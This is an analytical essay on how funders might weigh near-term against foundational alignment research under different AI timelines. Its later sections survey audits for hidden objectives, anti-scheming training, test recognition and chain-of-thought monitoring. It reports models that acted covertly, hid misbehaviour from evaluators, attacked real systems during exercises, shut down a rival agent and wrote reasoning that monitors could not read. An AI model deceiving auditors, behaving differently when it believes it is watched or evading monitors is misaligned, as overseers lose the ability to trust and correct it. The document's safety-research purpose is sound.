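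A funder can't use any of these forecasts directly as *p*, because *p* depends on when the deadline falls, which is probably before the events they predict. If the deadline came five years before transformative AI, for example, Ord's forecast would imply about a one in three chance of a deadline before 2029, instead of about one in ten.

A second correction goes in the opposite direction, toward later deadlines. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what will happen if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention, so a funder has to allow for the possibility that governments or companies will slow it down. Both corrections are hard to estimate, so a funder would do better to test several sets of probabilities than to search for the right one.

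### An invented example with equal leverage

The following numbers are invented. They describe a near-term agenda and a foundational one that cost the same, with three scenarios for the deadline.

| | Before 2029 | 2029–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability *p* | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Near-term: ready *r* | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Near-term: still holds *h* | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Near-term: *r* × *h*** | **0.56** | **0.32** | **0.16** |
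| Foundational: ready *r* | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Foundational: still holds *h* | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Foundational: *r* × *h*** | **0.018** | **0.225** | **0.54** |

If leverage is the same in every scenario, *w* is 1 throughout and the totals before multiplying by the benefit are

$$\text{near-term: } 0.3(0.56) + 0.4(0.32) + 0.3(0.16) = 0.344$$

$$\text{foundational: } 0.3(0.018) + 0.4(0.225) + 0.3(0.54) = 0.257$$

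The foundational agenda is worth more if its benefit is over 1.3 times as large (0.344 divided by 0.257). Someone who thinks current methods will only ever catch some misaligned behaviour, while a good theory could rule it out, would probably expect a much larger ratio.

The bar is low because obsolescence reduces the value of the near-term agenda almost as much as lateness reduces the value of the foundational one. The near-term agenda would score 0.616 instead of 0.344 if its methods held up as well in later periods as they do before 2029. The foundational agenda would score 0.54, roughly double its actual score, if its results were as likely to be ready in the first two periods as in the last.

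How fast *h* falls is largely a guess. Ord points out that nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models and no transformers, the architecture behind today's models. Even so, a method for testing whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest it is unobserved might still work after a change of architecture, whereas a tool for reading one model's internal states might fail on the next release. So *h* can differ a great deal between two near-term agendas, and a funder should estimate it separately for each.

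### Whether the long project has to start now

The example compares two projects that both begin today. A funder could also spend everything on near-term work for a few years, then turn to foundational research if the deadline hasn't arrived. Ord examined choices of this kind in a 2014 paper for the Global Priorities Project on the timing of work to reduce existential risk.

Ord's main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness. People see distant problems poorly, so they may spend a decade on the wrong risk, on the wrong part of it, or on something that mainstream researchers would have done anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. In the survey he cited, the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and a subgroup of leading AI researchers gave 2050.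 With 25 to 35 years to go, he wanted the movement to focus first on growing and working out its priorities.

This argument is much weaker today for work aimed at a deadline that may be two years away, because researchers can test their ideas on systems that resemble the ones they are worried about. Nearsightedness remains a serious problem for work aimed at 2040. It is also a serious problem for some foundational research, since a theory can be correct and still answer a question that turns out not to matter. That possibility lowers *h* or *b* in the formula, so the example's *h* of 0.9 is generous.

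The case for starting foundational work immediately depends mostly on what Ord called serial depth, meaning that some work has stages that people must finish in order. If a theory requires a long chain of discoveries, ten times as many researchers in the last two years can't make up for a late start. But Ord was less certain about this consideration than any other. The business examples he knew of suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most, and he couldn't tell how the benefit of starting early compared with the effort wasted if people worked on the wrong problem.

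A couple of years is probably too short for basic science, where results often build on one another for decades. Still, researchers rarely have to do every part of a foundational agenda in sequence, and they could do some parts side by side once they had more money. A funder who thinks much of the work is sequential should therefore ask researchers which steps have to come first, fund those now, and save for later the parts that more people could do at once. AI systems that do research might also shorten the sequence, which would raise *r* for every agenda with a long lead time.

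Ord also described course setting, which is work that shows whether an effort is heading in the right direction. The earlier the direction is corrected, the more later work benefits. The formula omits this benefit because it counts only an agenda's finished results. For example, a two-year theoretical project might show that a popular approach can't work and save other researchers from spending ten years on it. Ord exempted specialist research of this kind from his advice to wait, along with early research that gives a new field enough academic credibility to attract people. These exceptions support a small amount of foundational work even where the formula favours the near-term agenda, but they don't justify a large programme, because the first few researchers provide most of the information about direction.

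### The dispute over leverage

The terms *p*, *r* and *h* all concern timing. Leverage is how much difference the work makes in each case, and people disagree about it more sharply than about the dates.

Greenblatt agreed with many of the points in Ord's post but concluded that most people should focus on short timelines. If AI research is fully automated soon, few people will have worked on the risks, so each contributes more. They can also target their work better, because less will have changed between now and then. He thinks short timelines are riskier, and that riskier worlds offer more leverage for most kinds of work. He also expects work aimed at short timelines to be fairly useful if timelines turn out to be long, and finds that work aimed at long timelines tends to transfer less well to short ones in practice.

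The neglectedness argument is strong, but it assumes that people who join the field later will do work that substitutes for today's. If governments and companies spend heavily on safety in the 2030s, they may spend most of the money on testing the products of that time. A foundational agenda could then remain almost as neglected as it is now, and its leverage would fall much less than that of near-term work.

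Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* describes how beliefs about risk can favor focusing on either short or long timelines. Somebody who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall will probably place most of the danger in unusually short timelines, where nobody has time to prepare, and should concentrate on those. If they instead think catastrophe is very likely, they may expect humanity to survive only if it has a long time to prepare, and should invest in the longer timelines where success is possible. Effort makes the most difference when the outcome could go either way, so two people with the same forecast of AI progress can reasonably choose opposite agendas because they disagree about the level of risk.

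Delaney adds that it is easier to switch from a short-timeline plan to a long one than the other way round. If the deadline hasn't arrived by the end of 2029, there is still time to make a new plan. He notes an exception for work that takes many years in sequence and can't be rushed at the end. Overall, he thinks the reasons for focusing on short timelines are a bit stronger, and he suggests acting as if the deadline were around the 30th percentile of one's forecast. That is about the start of 2029 on Kokotajlo's forecast and around 2033 on Ord's.

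Delaney calls this rule very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh the effects of their actions across all timelines. The rule works reasonably well for a person who has to choose one job. A funder who applied it to a whole budget would give nothing to any project that takes ten years, however large the benefit, and would lose the hedge needed when a forecast spans a wide range of dates.

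#### An argument for medium timelines

In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note published by Forethought in January 2026, the philosopher Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor dispute the usual view. They compare scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They agree that short timelines are more neglected and riskier, but longer timelines give people who care about the problem more time to raise money, find recruits and understand what they are doing. They say the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the funding for AI safety, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would make it between two and six times as large.

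Their more original argument is that the value of preventing an AI takeover equals the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without one. If a small group would seize power with AI's help anyway, preventing a takeover by AI achieves less. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chances of avoiding four other bad outcomes, such as extreme concentration of power and a catastrophic war or pandemic, and multiplied the four chances together. Taylor got 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and MacAskill got 0.044 and 0.068.

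The future is therefore worth about 30% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one by Taylor's estimates, and about 50% more by MacAskill's. On MacAskill's figures, a researcher who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would have more leverage on the 2027 timeline only if they could reduce the risk there by more than 1.5 points. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start right away plausibly meet this condition and should focus on short timelines. They favour timelines closer to 2035 for funders, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. With more time, organisations can grow and train people, and funders might be able to pay for large amounts of human-level AI labour.

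The estimates themselves deserve little weight. The two authors differ by a factor of about five on the value of the 2027 future, and they describe several of their inputs as guesses they can't justify in detail. They warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked short timelines highest. The note also contains an arithmetic error. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, but the note lists 0.14. With the correct figure, Taylor's estimates make the future on the 2035 timeline worth about 75% more than on the 2045 timeline, rather than 93% more.

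MacAskill and Taylor consider the concept more important than the numbers, and they are right. A funder can't work out leverage from neglectedness alone.

This note offers limited support for foundational alignment research. MacAskill and Taylor think that work to prevent takeover has the highest leverage if AI research becomes fully automated within two to ten years. They favour focusing on timelines longer than ten years only for work that improves the future in other ways, such as preventing coups. Greenblatt, too, is most sympathetic to the counterargument based on this kind of work. Alignment research mostly aims to prevent takeover, so both sides give fairly low leverage to an alignment theory that would arrive in the 2040s.

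#### The multipliers 3, 1 and 1/3

Trevor Levin put numbers on the case for short timelines in Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, published in June 2026 by the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Levin thinks important decisions about AI will come both before and after transformative AI arrives, and some have probably been made already, so people shouldn't treat its arrival as a cut-off. He replaces the forecast of a capability with a distribution of "decision importance", the share of the important decisions that falls in each period. In a conversation with Levin, Greenblatt endorsed roughly 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later.

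Levin then multiplies each share by leverage, counting effort as three times as valuable before 2029 as in 2029–2036, and a third as valuable after 2036. Rescaled to total 100%, the shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, so the last period goes from the most important to the least.

Levin illustrates the effect with someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make each later year of work 40% more valuable. If transformative AI is certain to arrive at the end of 2033 and nothing afterwards counts, seven years of ordinary work are worth the same as five years at 1.4 times the value. With a spread of possible dates, the degree is slightly better than working, and including decision importance increases its advantage. Once he adds the multipliers, the degree is worse, because the student would be away in the years that count most.

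The evidence for the multipliers is very weak. Levin says he crudely repurposed them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal Coefficient Giving survey, and that they are quite possibly totally wrong. He finds the arguments for more extreme ratios about as good as the arguments for milder ones. The survey is also two years old, and the multipliers are supposed to reflect how neglected the field is, which may have changed since then. It is still useful to see how multipliers like these would affect the choice of agenda, since few people have offered any figures.

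### What leverage does to the example

With weights of 3, 1 and 1/3, the totals for the two invented agendas become

$$\text{near-term: } 3(0.168) + 0.128 + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.048) = 0.648$$

$$\text{foundational: } 3(0.0054) + 0.090 + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.162) = 0.160$$

The foundational agenda now needs a benefit about 4 times as large, up from 1.3 times. The forecast, the lead times and the chance of obsolescence are unchanged.

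The next table repeats the calculation with other people's dates. Kokotajlo's row uses Ord's breakdown of Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term. Ord's row is a rough reading of his median and 80% interval. Greenblatt's row replaces *p* with decision importance, as reported by Levin. The last two columns show how many times larger the foundational agenda's benefit has to be for the two agendas to tie.

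| Source of the dates | Before 2029 / 2029–2036 / later | Equal leverage | Weights 3, 1, 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.30 / 0.40 / 0.30 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Kokotajlo | 0.28 / 0.48 / 0.24 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Greenblatt (decision importance) | 0.15 / 0.45 / 0.40 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Ord | 0.10 / 0.35 / 0.55 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Replacing Kokotajlo's dates (median 2030) with Ord's (median 2038) roughly halves the required benefit, while replacing Levin's weights with equal ones cuts it by a factor of about two and a half. So in this example, Levin's crude guess about leverage changes the required benefit slightly more than the choice between the two forecasts does.

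Faster research would help the foundational agenda less than flatter leverage would. If better planning doubled the chance that its results were ready in 2029–2036, from 0.25 to 0.5, the required benefit under Levin's weights would fall from 4.0 to 2.6. Equal leverage would lower it to 1.3 with no improvement in the research. But the effect of leverage also depends on when results are ready. Heavy weights on the early years hurt the foundational agenda because it has almost nothing to offer before 2029. If its results were equally likely to be ready in every period, the same weights would raise the required benefit only from 0.6 to 0.9.

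Weights of 3, 1 and 1/3 are probably too steep for this comparison. Levin argues partly that people can aim better at a near date because they know which companies and techniques will matter. But the formula already has a term, *h*, for whether results will fit the systems of the time. If *h* covers that advantage, *w* should cover only what remains, mainly neglectedness, or the formula will count the same problem twice. Levin argues that research aimed at long timelines suffers from both problems because it has to guess at a distant situation. That is fair for research that depends on such guesses, but a theory meant to hold for any architecture depends on them less, so its supporters could reasonably ask for flatter weights. With weights of 2, 1 and 1/2, the foundational agenda in the invented example would need a benefit 2.7 times as large.

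MacAskill and Taylor's estimates give even flatter weights. Suppose a researcher could reduce takeover risk by the same amount on each of their three timelines, so that leverage varies only with the value of the future. If their 2027, 2035 and 2045 scenarios represent the three periods, the required benefit is between 1.4 and 1.5, hardly more than with equal leverage. Their preference for 2035 over 2027 helps the foundational agenda very little, because they also value the 2045 future less, and that is when most of the agenda's results would be ready.

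On the invented figures, a funder who expects foundational work to be twice as beneficial should choose it under equal leverage or MacAskill and Taylor's estimates, but not under Levin's. A better forecast of AI progress wouldn't settle that choice unless it changed the dates a lot. The funder would learn more by finding out how much an additional researcher adds to each agenda today, and how many others are likely to take up the same work if the deadline is late.

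## What methods for current models have yielded as safety evidence

Near-term agendas deserve priority only if *r* (the chance that results are ready by the deadline) is high and *h* (the chance that they still hold for the systems of that time) doesn't fall too quickly. There is now some evidence on both. In 2025 researchers published the main papers on auditing models for hidden aims, training them not to act covertly and monitoring their written reasoning. Developers have since drawn on this kind of work in public risk assessments. The results often came in under a year. However, OpenAI has already reported that monitoring of written reasoning works less well on its newest model.

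### Alignment audits

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has aims its developer didn't intend. Auditors question the model, put it in staged situations, search its training data and sometimes examine its internal activity. If they find nothing, either the model has no such aims or the auditors missed them, so the auditors need to be tested too.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective. Developers train models partly with reward models, which are programs that score answers and have blind spots. The researchers gave the model documents describing dozens of supposed blind spots, then trained it to exploit some of them. It went on to exploit others that appeared only in the documents, so it had learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly,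 not just the specific exploits it was trained to use.

Researchers planted a hidden aim in a model, and four teams investigated it without knowing what was wrong. The three teams that could use the model's weights and training data all found the aim. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not. This suggests that a developer's own auditors can find hidden aims, but that outsiders with ordinary access may miss them. However, a test of one aim in one model is too small to estimate how often audits succeed. Searching the training data may also help less when a bad aim arises by accident and no document describes it.

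At best, then, an audit supports the claim that a model has no dangerous aim of a kind its auditors could have found. Anthropic has used audits for roughly that purpose. Its models help with its research, so a misaligned one could make the next model less safe by inserting bugs or designing flawed experiments. According to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, the company's first report on this danger, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), cites audits as evidence that current models are unlikely to do this. The report came out seven months after the paper on hidden objectives.

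Anthropic cited audits again in its February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and concluded that the model had no dangerous coherent goals. It added that the model wasn't good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. Any conclusion from an audit depends on a claim like this, because a model that can fool its auditors will also pass.

Audits find many lesser faults. In internal trials, Opus 4.6 occasionally sent unauthorised emails and aggressively acquired login credentials, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Anthropic expected narrow faults, such as a backdoor that someone creates by tampering with the training data, to be the hardest to catch.

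These methods also miss things. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 attacked a real organisation's computer during a cyber exercise that was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic discovered this much later and disclosed it in September, as SC Media reported in *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. Its February report on the finished model therefore seems to have been written without knowledge of the attack. The incident shows that the behavioural evidence behind an assessment can be incomplete for months, but it isn't evidence of a hidden goal, since the model apparently thought the computer was part of the exercise.

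Limited internal use of an OpenAI model built for long tasks similarly revealed failures that none of the company's pre-release evaluations had caught. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and then restored limited access. This is a reasonable way to improve an audit, but it works only for failures that are survivable the first time they happen.

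Audits also produce far more text than people can read, so developers use AI to check it. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model look for deliberate underperformance in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic thought Opus was unlikely to underperform on purpose without ever mentioning this in its reasoning. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi objects that this assumption would probably fail when it mattered most. The checking model could also be unreliable. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, frontier models mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened downstream.

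### Training against covert behaviour

A developer can also try to train misbehaviour away. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to reduce covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information the user would want. They wrote a short set of rules against covert action and strategic deception, then trained models to recall those rules and reason about them before acting.

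The researchers tested the models in 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments that differed from the training examples. OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly in 13% of runs before training and 0.4% afterwards. For the smaller o4-mini, the rate fell from 8.7% to 0.3%. Since the rates fell in new environments, the models had learned more than the right answers to particular exercises. This could support a claim that covert action is rare across a broad range of situations.

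But the training may also have taught the models to recognise tests, or made them behave well mainly when they suspected one. The researchers checked this by editing the models' written reasoning. Covert action became more common when they removed remarks about being tested, and rarer when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

A rough calculation gives the size of the problem. Let *m* be the measured rate of covert action, *a* the share of tests that the model recognises, and *q* the rate in situations that it takes to be real. In the worst case the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, so

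$$m = (1-a)\,q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q = \frac{m}{1-a}$$

If the trained o3 recognised half of its tests and behaved perfectly in those, the measured rate of 0.4% would mean a rate of 0.8% in situations it thought were real. At 90% recognition the rate would be 4%, and at 97% it would be about 13%, no better than the measured rate before training. The true effect is probably smaller, because models don't behave perfectly in every test they recognise. A safety case that used the 0.4% figure would have to account for the share of tests the model recognised, which nobody can measure directly because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

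It is hard to tell how much this kind of training has contributed to the results of any published assessment. A year after the paper, OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than its predecessor and credited changes ranging from the mix of pre-training data to how answers were graded during reinforcement learning. The safety overview doesn't separate out the effect of anti-scheming training, so readers can see that the changes helped overall but not which ones are worth repeating.

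OpenAI's newer advice is to prevent bad habits earlier. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, its September guidelines call for AI agents and people to clean up training tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and for graders to penalise attempts to cheat. This is less ambitious than teaching a model not to scheme, but it might be more reliable because it removes a known cause of those habits.

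Evidence of good behaviour has also begun to affect what developers train. In August, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had, among other things, "more evidence of alignment" (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). It resumed the run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold. Research that takes years could contribute to such a decision only if it was already finished.

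### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens nearly all evidence from behaviour. According to the newsletter savvymonk, it was METR's main concern about Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6. METR also knew of some misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment hadn't caught.

The usual worry is that a model behaves well because it thinks somebody is watching. In 2026 developers also saw models attack real systems while describing them as part of an exercise. During one cyber evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic judged that the model's actions were consistent with knowing the setting was real. When researchers edited the transcript to make this more obvious, Mythos acknowledged a greater chance of doing real harm but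 still took offensive actions.

Correcting the mistaken belief that this was a test didn't stop the attack, so that belief can't be the whole explanation, at least in that case. Anthropic points out that the models only ever tried to solve the exercise they had been set, which is some evidence against a wider hidden goal. But Mythos didn't stop when it might have been harming somebody, and a safety case needs models to do so whatever they believe about their surroundings.

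The earlier Opus 4.6 incident looks more like an honest mistake. The model had accidentally disabled its intended target and tried to quit the exercise eight times before it looked for another way to finish. It considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party in only 1% of its reasoning blocks. When Anthropic questioned it later, it called the machine a target built for the exercise 79% of the time and a real machine that was still part of the exercise the other 21%. Anthropic is less concerned about this case than about the other three it has disclosed. SC Media reports that METR has agreed to investigate all four independently.

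Developers have a few partial remedies for test recognition. They can count how often a model mentions being tested, and OpenAI's guidelines call for thresholds on test recognition that would block a model from going further. But training a model until it stays below such a threshold might only teach it not to mention its suspicion. Researchers can also suppress signs of test recognition inside the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and see whether its behaviour gets worse.

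Another remedy is to test models on real work. OpenAI's replay of its engineers' tasks is much harder to distinguish from ordinary use than a staged temptation is, because most of the material is ordinary use. OpenAI's monitor raised serious flags against Astra in about six of every 10,000 tasks. But ordinary tasks seldom offer a chance to do something catastrophic, and tests that do offer one tend to look contrived.

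Counting failures also has a statistical limit. To be 95% confident that a model fails less often than some rate *p*, a developer needs roughly 3/*p* independent tests without a failure. For a rate of one in ten million, that means 30 million realistic tests, which no laboratory is likely to run for every model. A strong alignment argument will therefore need some reason to expect good behaviour beyond a long record of it, or a separate argument that failures would do limited damage.

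### Legible reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025) described monitoring a model's chain of thought, or written reasoning, as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Korbak and Balesni's co-authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, METR and the UK AI Security Institute, among others.

The strongest argument for trusting a model's written reasoning applies to hard tasks. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) draws on earlier findings that a model can't do a sufficiently hard task without writing out the steps, so it has to reveal some of its reasoning. The paper proposes measures of legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Scoring both takes only a capable language model and a suitable prompt, so a developer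 could track them from one release to the next.

In a safety case based on chain-of-thought monitoring, the developer would first show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without reasoning in writing (an inability argument), and then that a monitor would catch dangerous reasoning when it appeared (a control argument). Such a case is easier to establish than an alignment argument because it doesn't require showing that the model has good aims, but growing capabilities could undermine it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concluded that robust cases of this kind would need significant technical advances, including better ways to measure what a model can do without written reasoning, and ways to keep its reasoning readable or translate it when it isn't.

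Developers began using the idea before those advances arrived. In April 2026, nine months after the position paper, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview assessed opaque reasoning, among other capabilities. By September, OpenAI was monitoring full records of Astra's internal use, including its chains of thought.

Korbak and colleagues were right that the ability to monitor a model's reasoning is fragile, and training can damage it. If a grading program sees the reasoning and rewards what looks good, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning while doing something else. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally exposed the reasoning of several released models to graders. The community news post *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training* reports that the company found no clear sign that the models had become harder to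 monitor. OpenAI's September guidelines say that automated graders should not see the reasoning.

A model's architecture can also threaten this kind of evidence. Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and can therefore do more computation before producing any text. Some safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less alarmed about Astra itself than about the possibility that other companies might copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read their models' reasoning. One careful company can't protect this evidence for everyone, and Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

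Astra's system card also reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Stack notes that the drop appeared across most output lengths. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI saw no evidence of coded messages hidden in ordinary text, and most of the worrying results came from tests in which researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring. Pachocki and several colleagues had signed the 2025 position paper, as Gizmodo points out, so people at OpenAI had understood the danger for at least 14 months.

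A model can be harder to monitor and still behave better, because monitorability is how much a monitor can learn when a model misbehaves, not how often it misbehaves. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But some of the evidence for better behaviour comes from monitors that read reasoning. In the replay of internal tasks, Astra received 47% as many serious flags as Sol. If the monitor was also only 47% as likely to notice a problem in Astra as in Sol, the two models misbehaved equally often. That is probably too pessimistic, because the monitor also sees the model's actions, such as deleting a file, whatever the reasoning contains. However, without a separate estimate of how many problems the monitor misses, the flags can't show how much of the improvement is real.

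OpenAI has responded by looking for other evidence as well as trying to preserve the reasoning. It now runs classifiers on the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) the model writes, and passes possible problems to automated investigators. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% in total to the computing power used by the work it covers.

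OpenAI still treats monitorability as central. In late 2026 its leaders proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with evidence of adequate safeguards required before a model passes each one. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want the criteria for the first limit to focus on whether people can monitor the model, because they had found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. The requirement is sensible, but a developer that adopts it may have to stop at that limit until somebody finds another way to see what its models are doing.

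### Risk reports and outside review

A developer still has to combine these kinds of evidence into one judgement. An early attempt was Anthropic's pilot report, which Holden Karnofsky, who introduced nearcasting, co-wrote with three others. The team stopped collecting evidence on 20 August 2025 and finished the report on 26 October, so analysis, writing and review took about two months. They concluded that the risk from misaligned autonomous action by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. No decision depended on this conclusion, because Opus 4 was below the capability level at which Anthropic (2025) expected to need such a report.

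By the time it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic knew that later models would be near its threshold for automated AI research, and it promised sabotage reports for them. It published the report on Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its broader risk report for the same month begins with reasons to expect little misalignment even before any testing. These include experience with earlier models, the incentives created by training, and how hard researchers have found it to produce coherently or subtly misaligned models even on purpose. The report then gives the results of the alignment assessment.

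Someone who already thought misalignment unlikely will find a clean audit far more persuasive than someone who expected misalignment. Much of the case for safety therefore depends on the background reasons for thinking misalignment unlikely, which are harder to check than a test score. Of these reasons, experience with earlier models is the weakest if new abilities appear from one generation to the next.

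By April, Anthropic was paying more attention to how its own training might spoil the evidence. Its update for Mythos Preview has a section on "Goodharting", the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people optimise for it. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes an audit, the final pass is weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt would have been. The update also assesses whether the model can keep secrets and act carefully and decisively, abilities a model would need to fool its auditors.

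As an unusual extra check on the August report, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, confidential documents and source code, and asked it to review the section on misalignment. The 24-minute review described the section as honest and broadly faithful to what Anthropic believed internally, but criticised one passage as more reassuring than the facts allowed, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. The passage concerned a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, which had repeatedly failed for a collection of alignment research. This matters because a model trained on descriptions of alignment tests may recognise them more easily. The criticism is useful because people can verify it, but the general endorsement is worth much less, since it comes from one of the models whose alignment is in question.

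Other findings made the overall judgement less favourable. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent in an experiment where several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources. The model also hid some of its bad behaviour from evaluation. Anthropic designed these extreme, controlled settings to draw out bad tendencies. The inability claims were weakening too, because models scored too high on Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research for the tests to distinguish between them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) observes that the company kept its rating for the risk from automated research at "low" but with noticeably less conviction.

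Outside review adds some credibility. METR (2025) reviewed the pilot report using drafts with and without redactions, and agreed with its assessment of the risk. Anthropic also gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and found most of its evidence clearly presented. According to METR, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for the updated version of that review and shared a draft by its stress-testing team. The public version of Anthropic's report left out five passages that METR could read.

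This is much better than asking readers to trust the company, but the company still chooses what to share. Review also takes time. On 8 May, METR (2026) posted its assessment of the February report's section on automated research, which covers Opus 4.6 and less capable models. By then, Anthropic's update on the more capable Mythos Preview had been out for a month. As thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic plans a risk report every three to six months under its current scaling policy but says only that it will "work towards" comprehensive outside review.

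Greater access can also lead to disagreement. After METR studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's work, Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic removed much of the study's reasoning from the public version, including its analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate.

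OpenAI started later and began with training. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge at each level of capability and make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each case and that any one of them could veto the run. Under the guidelines, developers should also trace everything a misaligned model has been used for, such as producing training data or grading other models, because its influence would otherwise remain after the model was stopped.

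### Whether any published case rests mainly on alignment

No developer has yet published a safety case that rests mainly on evidence of alignment. Anthropic's risk reports come closest, but their claims about what the models are disposed to do depend on the claim that the models can't deceive their evaluators well enough to invalidate the evidence. Without that claim, we should expect good audit results from both an aligned model and a skilled deceiver. This is an inability argument, and like the others it may stop holding.

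In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that during research it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it also depends on other safeguards. It trains frontier models without live internet access, isolates them in several layers of sandboxes and virtual machines, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. These measures mostly support a control argument for safety. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI also has a system that can stop a research workload's further outputs within 35 seconds of an order.

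Once OpenAI's employees start using a model for practical work, it gains access to more of the internet and to the company's code, so sandboxing offers less protection. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, together with monitoring and other system-level protections. A developer therefore needs better alignment evidence just as the model gets more opportunities to do harm. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi draws on Anthropic's description of Mythos to point out that a model can be the best aligned so far and still have the most dangerous failures.

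### How quickly the methods delivered

Near-term methods have reached published assessments within months, which supports a high value for *r*. Publication dates understate the time they took, because work on a method starts well before its first paper and several of these methods build on older ones. The papers also often came from researchers at the companies that used the methods. A university group with no access to frontier models might wait much longer to see its method adopted. It is also easier for a method to be included in an assessment than to support its conclusion alone. Audits appeared in a risk report seven months after the first paper, but after 20 months they still can't support a case by themselves.

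The evidence on *h* is less favourable. The invented example gave near-term results an 80% chance of still holding for a deadline before 2029, but readable reasoning became noticeably less useful to monitors 14 months after the position paper. If that chance were 50% instead, the foundational agenda would need a benefit only 1.1 times as large under equal leverage, down from 1.3, and 2.9 times as large under Levin's weights, down from 4.0. Both changes help foundational work, though the near-term agenda keeps a clear advantage under Levin's steeper weights.

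The lead times below run from the first paper named here to a published assessment.

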